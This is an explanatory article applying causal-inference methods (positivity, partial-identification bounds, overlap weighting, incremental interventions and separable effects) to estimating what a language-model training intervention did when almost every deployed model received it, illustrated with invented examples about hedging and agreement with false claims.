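# Estimating what a training intervention did when nearly all deployed models received it

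## What comparison is missing when nearly every model got the same training?

The effect of a training intervention, such as a reward signal, a dataset or a whole stage of training, is the difference between how a language model behaves and how it would have behaved if its developer had trained it the same way without the intervention. Epidemiologists and economists usually estimate effects by comparing people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. That comparison is hard to make for deployed language models because developers give nearly all of them the same kinds of training, so a model that did not receive the intervention is rare or does not exist.

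Developers build an assistant in two broad phases. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, typically through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, which shifts it towards answers that earn a high reward. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "training recipe" for all the controllable parts of this process, such as architecture, data, settings and random seeds.

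Suppose an assistant hedges in 30 percent of its answers to medical questions, adding qualifications such as "this may not apply in your case", and its developer rewarded hedging during reinforcement learning. To find out what the reward did, the developer would have to compare that 30 percent with how often the assistant would hedge if it had been trained without the reward. The developer can measure the first rate precisely, but it can't measure the second because nobody trained that version of the model.

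### Potential outcomes and the effect of a recipe change

Statisticians call the two numbers potential outcomes and write them as Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a standard textbook, introduces the idea with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. The transplant caused his death only if he would have lived without it, and no record of his case shows whether he would have. One of the two outcomes is missing for every individual, so researchers normally estimate an average effect instead of individual effects, using a population in which some people received the treatment and others did not.

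For models, König and colleagues define the recipe-specific treatment effect:

effect = E[y(a) | recipe] − E[y(no change) | recipe]

Here y is the outcome, such as the share of answers that hedge, and a is the change to the recipe. E is the average over the random variation that remains once the developer has fixed the recipe. In the hedging case, the starting recipe is the deployed one without the reward, and the treatment adds the reward back. The effect is specific to that starting recipe, so a reward that adds 25 percentage points of hedging to one model may add two points to another whose fine-tuning data already contained many cautious answers.

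The ideal experiment would train many models with the change and many without it, then compare the averages. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, so developers can afford to train such a model only once, which is the premise of König and colleagues' argument. Researchers could avoid that cost by comparing existing models, but they may find that all of them were trained with the change.

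### What identification requires

In Hernán and Robins's definition, an effect is identifiable when the observed data and the stated assumptions together are compatible with only one value of it. Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, describe a failure of identifiability as two possible worlds that share a causal structure and produce identical data but differ in the effect. If the deployed assistant hedges in 30 percent of its answers, there could be one world where it would have hedged in 5 percent without the reward, so the reward added 25 points. In the other, it would have hedged in 30 percent anyway because it learned the habit from its pretraining text, so the reward added nothing. Both worlds produce the same logs from the deployed assistant, and collecting ten times as many logs would not distinguish them.

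Four conditions usually close the gap.

Consistency requires that a treated model's observed behaviour be its behaviour under the specific intervention being studied. "Hedging training" could mean a reward for admitting uncertainty or a few thousand fine-tuning examples full of disclaimers, and the two might leave different habits. Hernán and Robins make the same point about weight gain, which does not define a single counterfactual because a man who gains 20 kilograms by exercising less may face a different risk of heart attack from one who gains them by eating more. They also note that a study of exercise has to specify how people would otherwise spend the time. Similarly, a developer that removes 50,000 hedging examples can either shorten the fine-tuning or substitute other examples, and each choice produces a different untreated model.

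Exchangeability requires that treated and untreated models would have behaved alike, on average, under the same treatment. If the only assistants without the hedging reward date from 2022 and those with it from 2025, the two groups also differ in size, data and length of training, and these differences alone could explain a gap in hedging. König and colleagues identify calendar time as a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures may explain this, but so may training data, which developers tuned towards benchmark tasks over the same years. Analysts can weaken the exchangeability requirement by comparing only models that match on recorded traits such as size and release year. However, they can match only on traits that developers disclose, and they cannot confirm from data on existing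 models that the list of traits is complete.

Positivity requires that every kind of model have some chance of receiving the intervention and some chance of not receiving it. Hernán and Robins imagine a trial in which every participant gets a heart transplant, and they call the plan silly because it leaves no untreated group from which to compute the effect. Near-universal post-training has unintentionally produced much the same design, with few untreated models left for comparison.

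The last condition is no interference, which means that treating one unit must not change the outcome of another. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (Oganisian and Roy, 2020) gives the example of hospital patients who share a room, where giving one an antiviral drug lowers the other's risk of infection. Models can interfere with each other through training data. If a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, the small model's hedging depends on whether the large model received the reward, so the effect on the small model has no single value unless we specify what the large one received. Interference is even more direct within a single training run, because every document changes the parameters that process all the later ones.

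*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives a short, line-by-line derivation that uses the conditions. Let A be 1 for treated models and 0 for untreated ones, and let Z be the recorded traits.

E[Y(0)] = Σ E[Y(0) | Z = z] × Pr(Z = z)

E[Y(0)] = Σ E[Y(0) | A = 0, Z = z] × Pr(Z = z)

E[Y(0)] = Σ E[Y | A = 0, Z = z] × Pr(Z = z)

The first line splits the average by traits. The second replaces the average over all models with given traits by the average over the untreated ones, which requires exchangeability and positivity. The third replaces the potential outcome with the observed one, which requires consistency. The notation also assumes no interference, meaning that each model's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Now suppose that half of all models are small and half are large, that untreated small models hedge in 8 percent of answers, and that every large model received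 the reward. The sum becomes 0.5 × 8 percent plus 0.5 × an average over no models, so it is undefined no matter how good the data on small models are.

### Structural and random gaps

An empty group can arise in two ways. A structural violation of positivity means that units of some kind cannot receive the treatment, or cannot avoid it. Hernán and Robins give the example of a study of a workplace chemical, in which people who are off work cannot be exposed. A random violation is a gap that arises by chance in a finite sample. In their smoking data, none of the four white women aged 66 quit, although some women aged 65 did. Zivich and colleagues call the two kinds deterministic and stochastic, and explain that the first prevents identification, while the second leaves the effect identifiable but prevents the analyst from estimating it with the sample at hand.

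An analyst needs background knowledge to tell which kind of gap they face, because the data alone can't settle it. Zivich and colleagues show a table in which one group contains 15 treated people and no untreated ones, and offer two populations that could have produced it: one where people in that group can never go untreated, and one where they go untreated with a probability of 1 percent. In the second population, a draw of 15 people from that group would contain no untreated person about 86 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 15), so the empty cell is hardly evidence for either one.

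Whether a gap is random or structural matters because the remedies differ. For a random gap, an analyst can collect more units or fit a statistical model that fills the cell from its neighbours, which assumes that the model has the right form. For a structural gap, the options that Zivich and colleagues list are a narrower population, a different estimand, bounds (a range of values in place of a single number), or an estimate that rests entirely on a parametric form. A regression on a table of public models will return a figure for untreated frontier assistants even if the table contains none. Hernán and Robins warn that an analyst who fills an empty cell this way is in effect assuming that the gap is random.

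That assumption is hard to defend for frontier assistants. Zivich and colleagues point out that the two kinds of violation coincide when the units under study are the whole population. An analyst can list nearly all the frontier assistants on sale in a given year, so there is no larger sample to draw. A developer could train an untreated model, but Zivich and colleagues treat penicillin and penicillin allergy as a structural violation even though doctors occasionally prescribe the drug by mistake, and a model that developers could build but do not release fits the same description. The possibility of such a model still keeps the counterfactual well defined and leaves open the option of building one.

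### Three situations behind "no control group"

The phrase "no control group" can cover three situations, and each calls for a different kind of method.

When no untreated model exists, matching and reweighting don't help, and neither does choosing a more modest estimand. Zivich and colleagues show that the usual substitutes, such as the average effect among treated units, still need at least one group in which positivity holds. Without one, the data identify only the "natural course", which is the average outcome under the treatments that units actually received. For the hedging question, that is the 30 percent the developer already knew. An analyst can instead put bounds on the missing untreated outcome, use differences in how much of the intervention models received or when they received it, look for untreated items inside a single training run, or train an untreated model or a cheaper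 stand-in for one.

In other cases a few untreated models exist but differ from the treated ones in other ways. The obvious candidates are base models, early checkpoints and research models that skipped the relevant stage. Exchangeability is doubtful here, so suitable methods adjust for recorded differences or replace exchangeability with a milder assumption, for example that both groups would have followed parallel trends. But adjustment makes positivity harder to satisfy. If an analyst compares only models of the same size and year, positivity has to hold within every combination of size and year, which König and colleagues describe as a substantially stronger requirement. With only a handful of untreated models, some combinations may have no untreated model to compare against.

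The remaining situation is a bundle, where untreated units are plentiful but the component of interest never occurs alone. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (Pitts, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from records of about 16.8 million deliveries under Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Earlier work on the same records had found a 31 percent higher risk of behavioural disorders among children whose mothers had an appendix or gallbladder operation during pregnancy. Either the anaesthetic drugs or the surgery might explain the excess. Millions of mothers had neither, but no mother in the data had anaesthesia without surgery. Discarding the groups with poor overlap would discard everyone, and the usual reweighting methods need at least one case of anaesthesia alone. The paper uses separable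 effects, which define what each component would do if a doctor could give it without the other. A developer creates the same structure by introducing a hedging reward, new refusal data and a longer reinforcement learning stage in one release. Every model then has all three or none, so adding more models of either sort does not help separate their effects.

### Models, training items and responses

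How much evidence a dataset holds depends on what counts as one unit. The unit could be the trained model, a single training item (a document or an example), or a prompt with its response. The choice depends on how the treatment reaches the units. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites econometric work by Abadie and colleagues for the rule that the way researchers sample units and assign treatments determines the grouping, and that correlation within groups is not enough to determine it.

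A reward for hedging acts on a whole model, so the model is the unit of comparison. Documents can be the units when studying whether including a document in training changes the model's behaviour towards that same document, since a single run offers many documents that were included and many that were left out. This is a narrower question than what the data did to the model as a whole. Prompts and responses are the units when a developer randomises something for each request, such as an instruction to avoid disclaimers. That experiment estimates the instruction's effect on a model whose training is the same in both groups.

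If one million logged responses from the hedging assistant are independent draws, they pin down its hedging rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. The log can't be used to estimate the effect of the reward, because every response comes from a treated model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers from one model version may be independent draws from that model's output distribution, but they share parameters and training history, so they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication to analyse them as if they were separate participants. When a researcher averages 20 runs of a model into one mean, the analysis has one unit, and adding runs doesn't change that.

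Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* credits to Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of responses per model and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same model, which nobody can estimate from a single model. The effective sample size is the nominal sample size divided by the design effect. With a million responses and a ρ of only 0.01, the design effect is about 10,000, and the log holds as much information about what the recipe produces as 100 responses, one from each of 100 separately trained models. Ten million responses would still be equivalent to about 100, since the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ.

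Observations within each model also need to be grouped. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow fine-tuning can produce broadly harmful behaviour, treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. This grouping suits claims about how the tested models behave on new prompts. Claims about what a training method does to models in general need many models, which are scarce. According to *GYROval*, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent have an actual rate of 8 to 12 percent on panels of 11 to 20 models, and the usual minimum is around 50 groups. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* advises researchers with very few models to describe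 the ones they tested and make no claims about models in general.

### Four types of validity

Every method for recovering the missing comparison replaces the ideal experiment with something easier to carry out and relies on added assumptions. König and colleagues adapt four types of validity from the social sciences to judge these replacements.

| Type of validity | What has to hold | How an estimate of the hedging effect could fail |
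|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The estimate from a finite, noisy sample is close to the quantity it targets | Two treated and two untreated models differ by chance from run to run |
| Internal | That quantity is a causal effect and not a mere association | The untreated models are also older and smaller |
| External | The effect carries over to the recipe in question | The reward changes a small model far more than a frontier one |
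| Construct | The measured treatment and outcome stand for those in the question | The researcher counts the word "may" and calls the total hedging |

External validity and construct validity are easy to confuse. External validity concerns whether a result holds under another training recipe, whereas a study that lacks construct validity answers a different causal question from the one intended. König and colleagues give an example of the second problem from privacy research. To estimate how much private data a model leaks after one pass over it in pretraining, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on the data several times. This measures a real effect of a different treatment, and it tends to overstate the leak because repeated passes strengthen memorisation.

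König and colleagues describe a characteristic weakness for each shortcut. Experiments on small models have strong internal validity but doubtful external validity. Using treatments or outcomes that take fewer resources puts construct validity at risk. Confounding threatens the internal validity of comparisons among existing models, and interference threatens that of comparisons within one run. They support these profiles with cases from the literature but do not measure how often or how badly each threat distorts a result, so the profiles identify the likely error but not its size. To estimate the size, the most direct check they name is to run the ideal experiment as well and see whether the answers agree.

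## What can be concluded from treated models alone?

A behaviour measured as a rate must lie between 0 and 1, which limits what any untreated model could have done. The economist Charles Manski based a method on this fact in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989). The analyst gives the missing outcomes their lowest and highest possible values and reports the resulting range of effects.

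In an invented example, developers trained 38 of the 40 assistants on the market not to agree with users' false claims. These 38 agree with such claims 30 percent of the time, while the two that did not get the training agree 60 percent of the time. The trained assistants' rate is 30 percentage points lower, but this difference equals the effect of the training only if the two groups are exchangeable, and the two assistants without the training probably differ from the other 38 in many other ways.

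The methods in this section come from research on subjects such as wages, medicine and criminal justice, so their application to language models here is illustrative. König and colleagues say that researchers who compare public models have used surprisingly little formal causal inference.

### Bounds without further assumptions

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives Manski's bounds by splitting each average outcome into an observed part and a missing part. For the untreated outcome:

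E[Y(0)] = E[Y(0) | A = 0] × Pr(A = 0) + E[Y(0) | A = 1] × Pr(A = 1)

E[Y(0)] = 0.60 × 0.05 + u × 0.95

Here u is the rate at which the 38 treated models would have agreed with false claims without the training. Nobody can observe u, but it lies between 0 and 1, so E[Y(0)] lies between 0.03 and 0.98. The treated outcome also has a missing part, the rate v at which the two untreated models would have agreed if they had received the training:

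E[Y(1)] = 0.30 × 0.95 + v × 0.05

This average lies between 0.285 and 0.335. The effect therefore lies between 0.285 − 0.98 = −0.695 and 0.335 − 0.03 = 0.305, so the training may have cut the rate by almost 70 percentage points or raised it by about 30. These bounds still require consistency and no interference, although they are often called no-assumption bounds.

The interval always has a width of exactly 1. We observe only one of each model's two potential outcomes, so the weights on u and v (0.95 and 0.05) add up to 1, and moving both unknowns from one extreme to the other shifts the effect by 1. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states this result for any outcome between 0 and 1 and adds that the interval always contains zero. If the training changed nothing in any model, u would be 0.30, v would be 0.60, and both averages would be 0.315. The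 data can't rule this out, whatever the observed rates are, so the bounds can never establish the direction of an effect without further assumptions.

Without any data, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data have halved the range. More data of the same kind, such as 400 models with the same shares and rates, would give the same interval. An even split of 20 treated and 20 untreated models would also leave the width at 1, and E[Y(0)] and E[Y(1)] would each have a range of 0.5. With 38 treated and 2 untreated models, almost all of the uncertainty is in the untreated outcome, because the range is 0.95 for E[Y(0)] and 0.05 for E[Y(1)].

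The width also depends on the outcome's possible range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of this approach, shows that with two treatments the width equals the highest possible outcome minus the lowest. If the outcome were response length, with no upper limit, the interval would be infinitely wide. If an analyst could defend the claim that every missing rate lies between 0.20 and 0.80, the interval would shrink to between −0.495 and 0.105, but support for that claim would have to come from outside the table of 40 models.

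### Assumptions about direction

A common way to tighten the bounds is to assume that the treatment can move the outcome in only one direction. *Monotone Treatment Response* (Manski, 1997) studies this kind of assumption. In the example, we would assume that the training never makes a model agree with false claims more often. The 38 treated models would then have agreed at least 30 percent of the time without the training, and the two untreated models would agree at most 60 percent of the time with it. E[Y(0)] now lies between 0.315 and 0.98, E[Y(1)] lies between 0.285 and 0.315, and the effect lies between −0.695 and 0.

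The new upper limit of zero only restates the assumption, so the interval is not evidence that the training worked. The lower limit is unchanged. In its standard form, the assumption must hold for every model, so a single model that learned to agree more often would violate it. These bounds require only that the training does not raise the average rate in either group. Even that could fail if, for example, the training examples taught models to dispute crude falsehoods and accept subtle ones.

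An analyst may know more about why developers trained some models than about what the training did. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes an assumption that uses such knowledge, called monotone treatment selection. It requires that if all units had been in the same condition, those that took the treatment would have had outcomes at least as high, on average, as the others. For the 40 assistants, this would mean that developers trained the models most inclined to agree with users. The 38 trained models would then have agreed at least 60 percent of the time without the training, the two untrained ones would agree at most 30 percent of the time with it, and the effect would lie between −0.695 and −0.30.

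That interval excludes zero, but the opposite assumption is just as plausible. The two untreated models may come from a careless developer and would agree more than the others regardless of training. Reversing the assumption gives an interval from −0.30 to 0.305, which includes zero. The raw difference of 30 points is therefore the smallest possible reduction if developers trained the worst models, and the largest possible if they left the worst models untrained.

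Another option is to use an instrument, which is a trait that affects whether a model gets the training but is unrelated to how models would behave, on average, with or without the training. Suppose that 20 of the assistants come from a country that requires the training and 20 from a country that does not, and that both untreated models come from the second. If the treated models agree 30 percent of the time in each country, E[Y(1)] is 0.30 in the first country, where every model is treated. In the second, one model in ten is untreated, so E[Y(0)] lies between 0.06 and 0.96. The analyst assumes that both averages are the same in the two countries and can therefore combine these results. The effect then lies between −0.66 and 0.24, so the instrument reduces the width of the range only from 1 to 0.90.

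Manski and Pepper, in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, used a weaker kind of instrument, which may be related to the average outcome as long as the relationship runs in one direction. Their instrument was aptitude test scores, which they used to study how schooling affects wages. It did little to narrow the bounds by itself, but the bounds became fairly tight once they also assumed monotone response and monotone selection. Because such results depend heavily on the assumptions made, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one shrinks the bounds.

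### Repairs that produce a single number

Bounds answer the original question, but only with a range of values. The other remedies for poor overlap give a single number, but researchers must change the question or add a statistical model to get it. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) also mentions adjusting for fewer traits.

We can compare them by adding one trait, model size, to the example. Thirty of the 40 assistants are frontier models and ten are small, and both untreated models are small. The treated frontier models agree with false claims 26 percent of the time and the eight treated small ones 45 percent, so the average is still 30 percent. A model's probability of treatment given its traits, called the propensity score, is 1 for frontier models and 0.8 for small ones. Adjusting for fewer traits would mean ignoring size. Positivity would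 then hold, since 2 of the 40 models are untreated, but the estimate would return to the raw difference of 30 points, which is partly due to small models agreeing more.

**Trimming** removes units whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, the analyst discards all 30 frontier models and compares the treated and untreated small models. The estimate is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15, half the raw difference. If the two groups are exchangeable, this is a sound estimate of the effect on small models, but it does not measure the effect on the frontier models that prompted the question.

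In a realistic dataset it can be hard to tell which models the trimmed estimate describes. Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, point out that a cut-off on the propensity score does not show which kinds of units it removed. They instead use a decision tree that splits units by their traits and flags the groups without enough overlap. An analyst can then describe the remaining population in words, such as "models under ten billion parameters released before 2024".

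**Overlap weights** replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one by weighting each unit by its probability of being in the other group, treated or untreated. Treated frontier models get a weight of 0. The eight treated small models get 0.2 each and the two untreated ones 0.8 each, so both sides total 1.6 and the estimate is again −0.15. If the data also included a group in which half the models were treated, that group would count for more per model than the small models do. The estimate therefore describes the models whose treatment was most uncertain, which excludes frontier assistants because their developers had little doubt about whether to train them.

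**Outcome-model extrapolation** keeps all 40 models in the question and predicts the missing outcomes. Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, explains that a regression imposes no restrictions when it has as many parameters as there are quantities to estimate. With size coded as 0 for small and 1 for frontier, that regression would be:

rate = b0 + b1 × treated + b2 × size + b3 × treated × size

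The regression has four parameters for four groups, but the table has no untreated frontier models, so the analyst can estimate only three of them. Dropping b3 makes the other three estimable by assuming that the training has the same effect at both sizes. The regression then predicts that frontier models would agree 41 percent of the time without the training, which is their actual 26 percent plus the 15-point drop seen in the small models. Nothing in the data supports zero for b3 over any other value.

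An ordinary regression also tends to understate the uncertainty of such a prediction. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (Zhu, Mitra and Roy, 2021) deals with this by treating the effect as an unknown smooth function of the traits. A Gaussian process prior is a probability distribution over such functions in which units with similar traits have similar effects. The more a unit's traits differ from those of the units that could inform its counterfactual, the wider its interval.

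They write out the variance for a case with one treated and one untreated unit. Their formula carries over to the 40 assistants if the groups swap roles, so that "treatment" means withholding the training and the well-measured behaviour of trained models serves as the baseline. Given that baseline, the variance of the effect for a trained model whose only untrained neighbour is at distance D is:

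variance = h² × [1 − h² / (s² + h²) × exp(−(D / L)²)]

Here h is the spread of effects that the prior allows, s is the noise in the measured outcome, and L is the distance over which effects change noticeably. If h = 0.2, s = 0.1 and L is a tenfold difference in parameter count, the standard deviation of the estimated effect is about 0.09 for a trained model the same size as its untrained neighbour, 0.17 for one ten times larger, and 0.20 for one a thousand times larger. In the last case the neighbour adds almost no information, so the estimate is close to the prior, which is centred on an effect of zero. Zhu and colleagues designed the method for random gaps and consider trimming and weighting better suited to structural gaps, which are the kind found with frontier assistants.

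### Changing how often models receive the training

**Incremental interventions** keep the same population but change the treatment comparison. The analyst asks what would happen if the odds of getting the training were higher or lower, rather than comparing a world where every model gets it with one where none does. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with people on probation, some of whom must attend mental health services as a condition of their release. Nobody could realistically stop all probationers from attending, but a policy such as a transport subsidy could shift the odds of attendance.

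If p is a unit's probability of treatment and d is the number that multiplies its odds, the new probability is:

q = dp / (dp + 1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1. Halving them (d = 0.5) gives 9.5 to 1, so q is about 0.905. If the 40 assistants were exchangeable regardless of size, the average rate of agreement would rise from 31.5 to about 32.9 percent. For p = 1, the formula gives d/d, so q stays at 1 whatever d is.

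The method avoids the positivity assumption by leaving always-treated units as they are, so their untreated outcomes never enter the calculation. Once the treatment model includes size, the 30 frontier assistants keep a treatment probability of 1, and halving the odds of treatment lowers the probability for small models from 0.8 to 0.667. The average rate over all 40 models rises from 31.5 to 32 percent, entirely because of the small models. Bonvini and colleagues show that the result approaches E[Y(0)] as the odds multiplier d approaches 0, but only if positivity holds. Positivity fails in this example, so the result instead approaches 34.5 percent, the average when all small models are untreated and all frontier models are still treated.

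Ring and Schomaker object that this resolves the trade-off one-sidedly, because it gets an estimate by moving away from the original question, and that the result can be hard to interpret. The objection is weaker when the decision is about the odds of adopting the training, as it would be for a regulator considering a subsidy that makes some developers more likely to adopt it. But the estimate does not tell a developer what the training did to its own frontier model.

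### When the last untreated models disappear

Now suppose the two remaining models had also received the training, and all 40 agree with false claims 30 percent of the time.

| Method | Quantity | Two untreated models | No untreated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-assumption bounds | Average effect, all models | −0.695 to 0.305 | −0.70 to 0.30 |
| Training never raises the rate | Average effect, all models | −0.695 to 0 | −0.70 to 0 |
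| Developers trained the worst models | Average effect, all models | −0.695 to −0.30 | −0.70 to 0.30 |
| Trimming | Effect in small models | −0.15 | No models left |
| Overlap weights | Effect where treatment was in doubt | −0.15 | Undefined, all weights are 0 |
| Regression with equal effects | Average effect, all models | −0.15 | Undefined |
| Gaussian process | Average effect, all models | An estimate that nears the prior for frontier models | The prior |
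| Incremental intervention, d = 0.5 | Change in the average rate | +0.005 | 0 by construction |

With only treated models, trimming and overlap weights fail visibly. The regression does too, because every model has the same value for treatment, so the analyst can't separate the treatment coefficient from the constant. Selection assumptions and instruments no longer help, because both work by comparing treated models with untreated ones.

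The other two failures are easier to miss because the software still returns an answer. A Gaussian process gives an estimated effect of zero and an interval around it, but both come from the prior because the data include no models whose developers withheld the training. An incremental analysis gives an average of 30 percent for every value of d. A reader could take this flat line as evidence that the training has no effect, but the line would be just as flat if the training had cut the rate from 90 percent to 30 percent.

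The no-assumption bounds, monotone response and a limit on the plausible range can all still be used when every model was treated. Losing the two untreated models moves the no-assumption bounds by only half a point. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* notes that monotone-response bounds remain informative about an outcome even when no unit received the corresponding treatment, and here they put the untreated rate at 0.30 or more. If the untreated rate would have been between 0.20 and 0.80, the effect lies between −0.50 and 0.10, and adding monotone response narrows that to between −0.50 and 0. The same worst-case reasoning applies to deployment logs in which some kinds of response never appear. Extrapolating from models that got less of the training to models that got none requires assumptions about dose. To narrow the interval further, an analyst needs outside evidence on how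 often these models would have agreed with false claims if their developers had never trained them not to.

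## Can one component of a training bundle be separated from the others?

When developers introduce several interventions together, analysts can't directly observe what any one of them did by itself. They can still estimate one component's separable effect if the components influence the outcome by different routes and the data include measurements along one of those routes.

### The nicotine-free cigarette

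The idea grew out of a thought experiment by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) sets it in a trial of a programme to stop smoking, in which everyone in the programme quits and everyone else keeps smoking. The researchers record who develops high blood pressure and who later has a heart attack. Nicotine-free cigarettes will soon go on sale, and the researchers want to know how many heart attacks there would be if every smoker switched to them, but nobody in the trial has ever smoked one.

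Smoking (A) is a bundle of nicotine (N) and everything else in a cigarette (O). Smokers get both and quitters get neither. Y(n, o) is the outcome for a person with nicotine exposure n and exposure o to everything else. The trial provides data on Y(1, 1) and Y(0, 0), but the question is about Y(0, 1).

In the thought experiment, nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the cigarette has no effect on blood pressure. A person who switched to nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of a quitter and, at that blood pressure, a smoker's risk of a heart attack. The researchers know how common high blood pressure is among quitters and how often smokers with and without it have heart attacks, so they can calculate the heart attack risk for people who switch.

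Blood pressure is a mediator, a variable through which the treatment acts on the outcome. Pearl told such stories to show why an effect defined by holding the mediator at a particular value matters in practice. In 2010 Robins and Richardson observed that the intervention in the cigarette story is on the cigarette, not on anyone's blood pressure. They rebuilt the theory around interventions on the components of a treatment. The name "separable effects" came later, from work on diseases where death can occur before the outcome of interest. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues, 2020) extended that work to patients whose health changes during the study.

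A component need not be a physical ingredient. In *Separable effects for adherence*, Wanis, Stensrud and Sarvet (2023) treat a blood pressure drug's price, which affects whether patients keep taking it, as one component and the drug's remaining features as the other.

### Deriving the formula

Let M be the mediator and C the traits recorded before treatment. The target is the average outcome when N is set to a and O is set to b. The sums run over all values m of the mediator and c of the traits:

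E[Y(a, b)] = Σ E[Y(a, b) | M(a, b) = m, c] × P(M(a, b) = m | c) × P(c)

E[Y(a, b)] = Σ E[Y(a, b) | M(a, b) = m, c] × P(M(a, a) = m | c) × P(c)

E[Y(a, b)] = Σ E[Y(b, b) | M(b, b) = m, c] × P(M(a, a) = m | c) × P(c)

E[Y(a, b)] = Σ E[Y | m, A = b, c] × P(m | A = a, c) × P(c)

The first line splits the average by traits and mediator, which requires no assumptions about the treatment. The second line replaces M(a, b) with M(a, a), which is valid only if O does not affect the mediator.

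The third line replaces the outcome under N = a with the outcome under N = b, among units with the same mediator value. This requires that N affect the outcome only through the mediator, and that the mediator and the outcome share no unrecorded cause. If they shared one, units that reach a given mediator value with N would differ from units that reach it without N, and their outcomes might differ too.

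The last line replaces potential outcomes with observed ones. This step requires consistency, including the assumption that giving both components separately has the same result as giving the bundle. It also requires exchangeability between treated and untreated units with the same traits.

Every term in the final formula conditions on a single value of A, so the data don't need to include units that received one component without the other. The formula requires only a milder form of positivity, in which every combination of traits includes both treated and untreated units, and every mediator value that occurs when A = a also occurs when A = b.

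### Why natural effects are harder to test

Pearl's natural direct effect uses the same formula but is defined differently. It compares a person's outcome if they quit with their outcome if they smoked but had the blood pressure they would have had if they had quit. To observe the second outcome, researchers would need to make someone quit, record their blood pressure, and then make the same person smoke while holding their blood pressure at that level. Robins and colleagues call such a quantity "cross-world" because it combines what would happen to one person under two incompatible treatments.

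The natural direct effect equals the formula only if a person's mediator under one treatment is unrelated to their outcome under the other, given their traits. No experiment that randomises the treatment and the mediator can test this assumption. Robins and colleagues construct a case in which it fails and such an experiment would not reveal the failure. One group enters a trial that randomly assigns ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, and gives everyone access to a clinic that treats side effects. A second group has no clinic, and its members decide for themselves whether to take the drug. People vary in how willing they are to accept medical care. In the trial, this willingness affects vision through use of the clinic but doesn't affect who gets the drug. In the second group, it affects who takes the drug but has no other effect on vision.

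Within each group, then, nothing confounds the relationship between the drug and vision. But the people who would choose the drug are also the ones who would use the clinic if they had access, so the formula gives the wrong natural direct effect. An experiment that opened the clinic to the second group could reveal the problem, because it would change one component (access to the clinic) without changing the other.

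Separable effects therefore have the advantage that a future experiment could check them. Wanis and colleagues compare seven ways to define a drug's effect when patients differ in how faithfully they take it. They classify the assumptions behind separable effects as testable in principle and those behind natural direct effects as untestable. This advantage depends on researchers eventually being able to give the components separately. Until they do, the assumptions are as uncertain as any others about unobserved outcomes.

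### Anaesthesia and surgery

Pitts and colleagues applied the formula to the Medicaid records, in which every mother who had an appendix or gallbladder operation also had general anaesthesia. O is the toxic effect of the anaesthetic drugs on the fetal brain, and N is everything else that comes with an operation. After exclusions, the data covered 31,494 children whose mothers had both and 14,307,152 whose mothers had neither. The outcome was the child's age at first diagnosis of a behavioural disorder such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, conduct disorder, depression or anxiety.

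Researchers who use separable effects usually start with a mediator and then look for components that fit it, an approach critics find contrived. Pitts and colleagues started with two real components and looked for enough mediators to account for the whole effect of surgery. These included infection, haemorrhage, blood transfusion, hospital stays of more than seven days, repeat opioid prescriptions, emergency visits, premature birth and low birth weight. They fitted a survival model for the diagnosis and a separate regression for each mediator, then put the fitted values into the formula.

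By age 10, anaesthesia alone raised the estimated risk by 13 percent compared with neither exposure (relative risk 1.13, 95 percent interval 1.10 to 1.16). Adding surgery multiplied the risk by a further 1.02 (1.005 to 1.04), and the joint relative risk was 1.16 (1.12 to 1.19). If the assumptions hold, anaesthesia accounts for most of the excess risk.

The most doubtful assumption is that surgery acts only through the recorded mediators. It could also act through acute inflammation or the mother's use of paracetamol, neither of which is in the data. Pitts and colleagues therefore calculated how the result would change if surgery also raised the risk directly, with the mediators held fixed. A direct relative risk of 1.10 would make the estimated effect of anaesthesia statistically insignificant, 1.13 would reduce it to zero, and 1.16 would make anaesthesia appear significantly protective.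 The joint excess is only 16 percent, so a modest unrecorded effect of surgery could account for nearly all of it.

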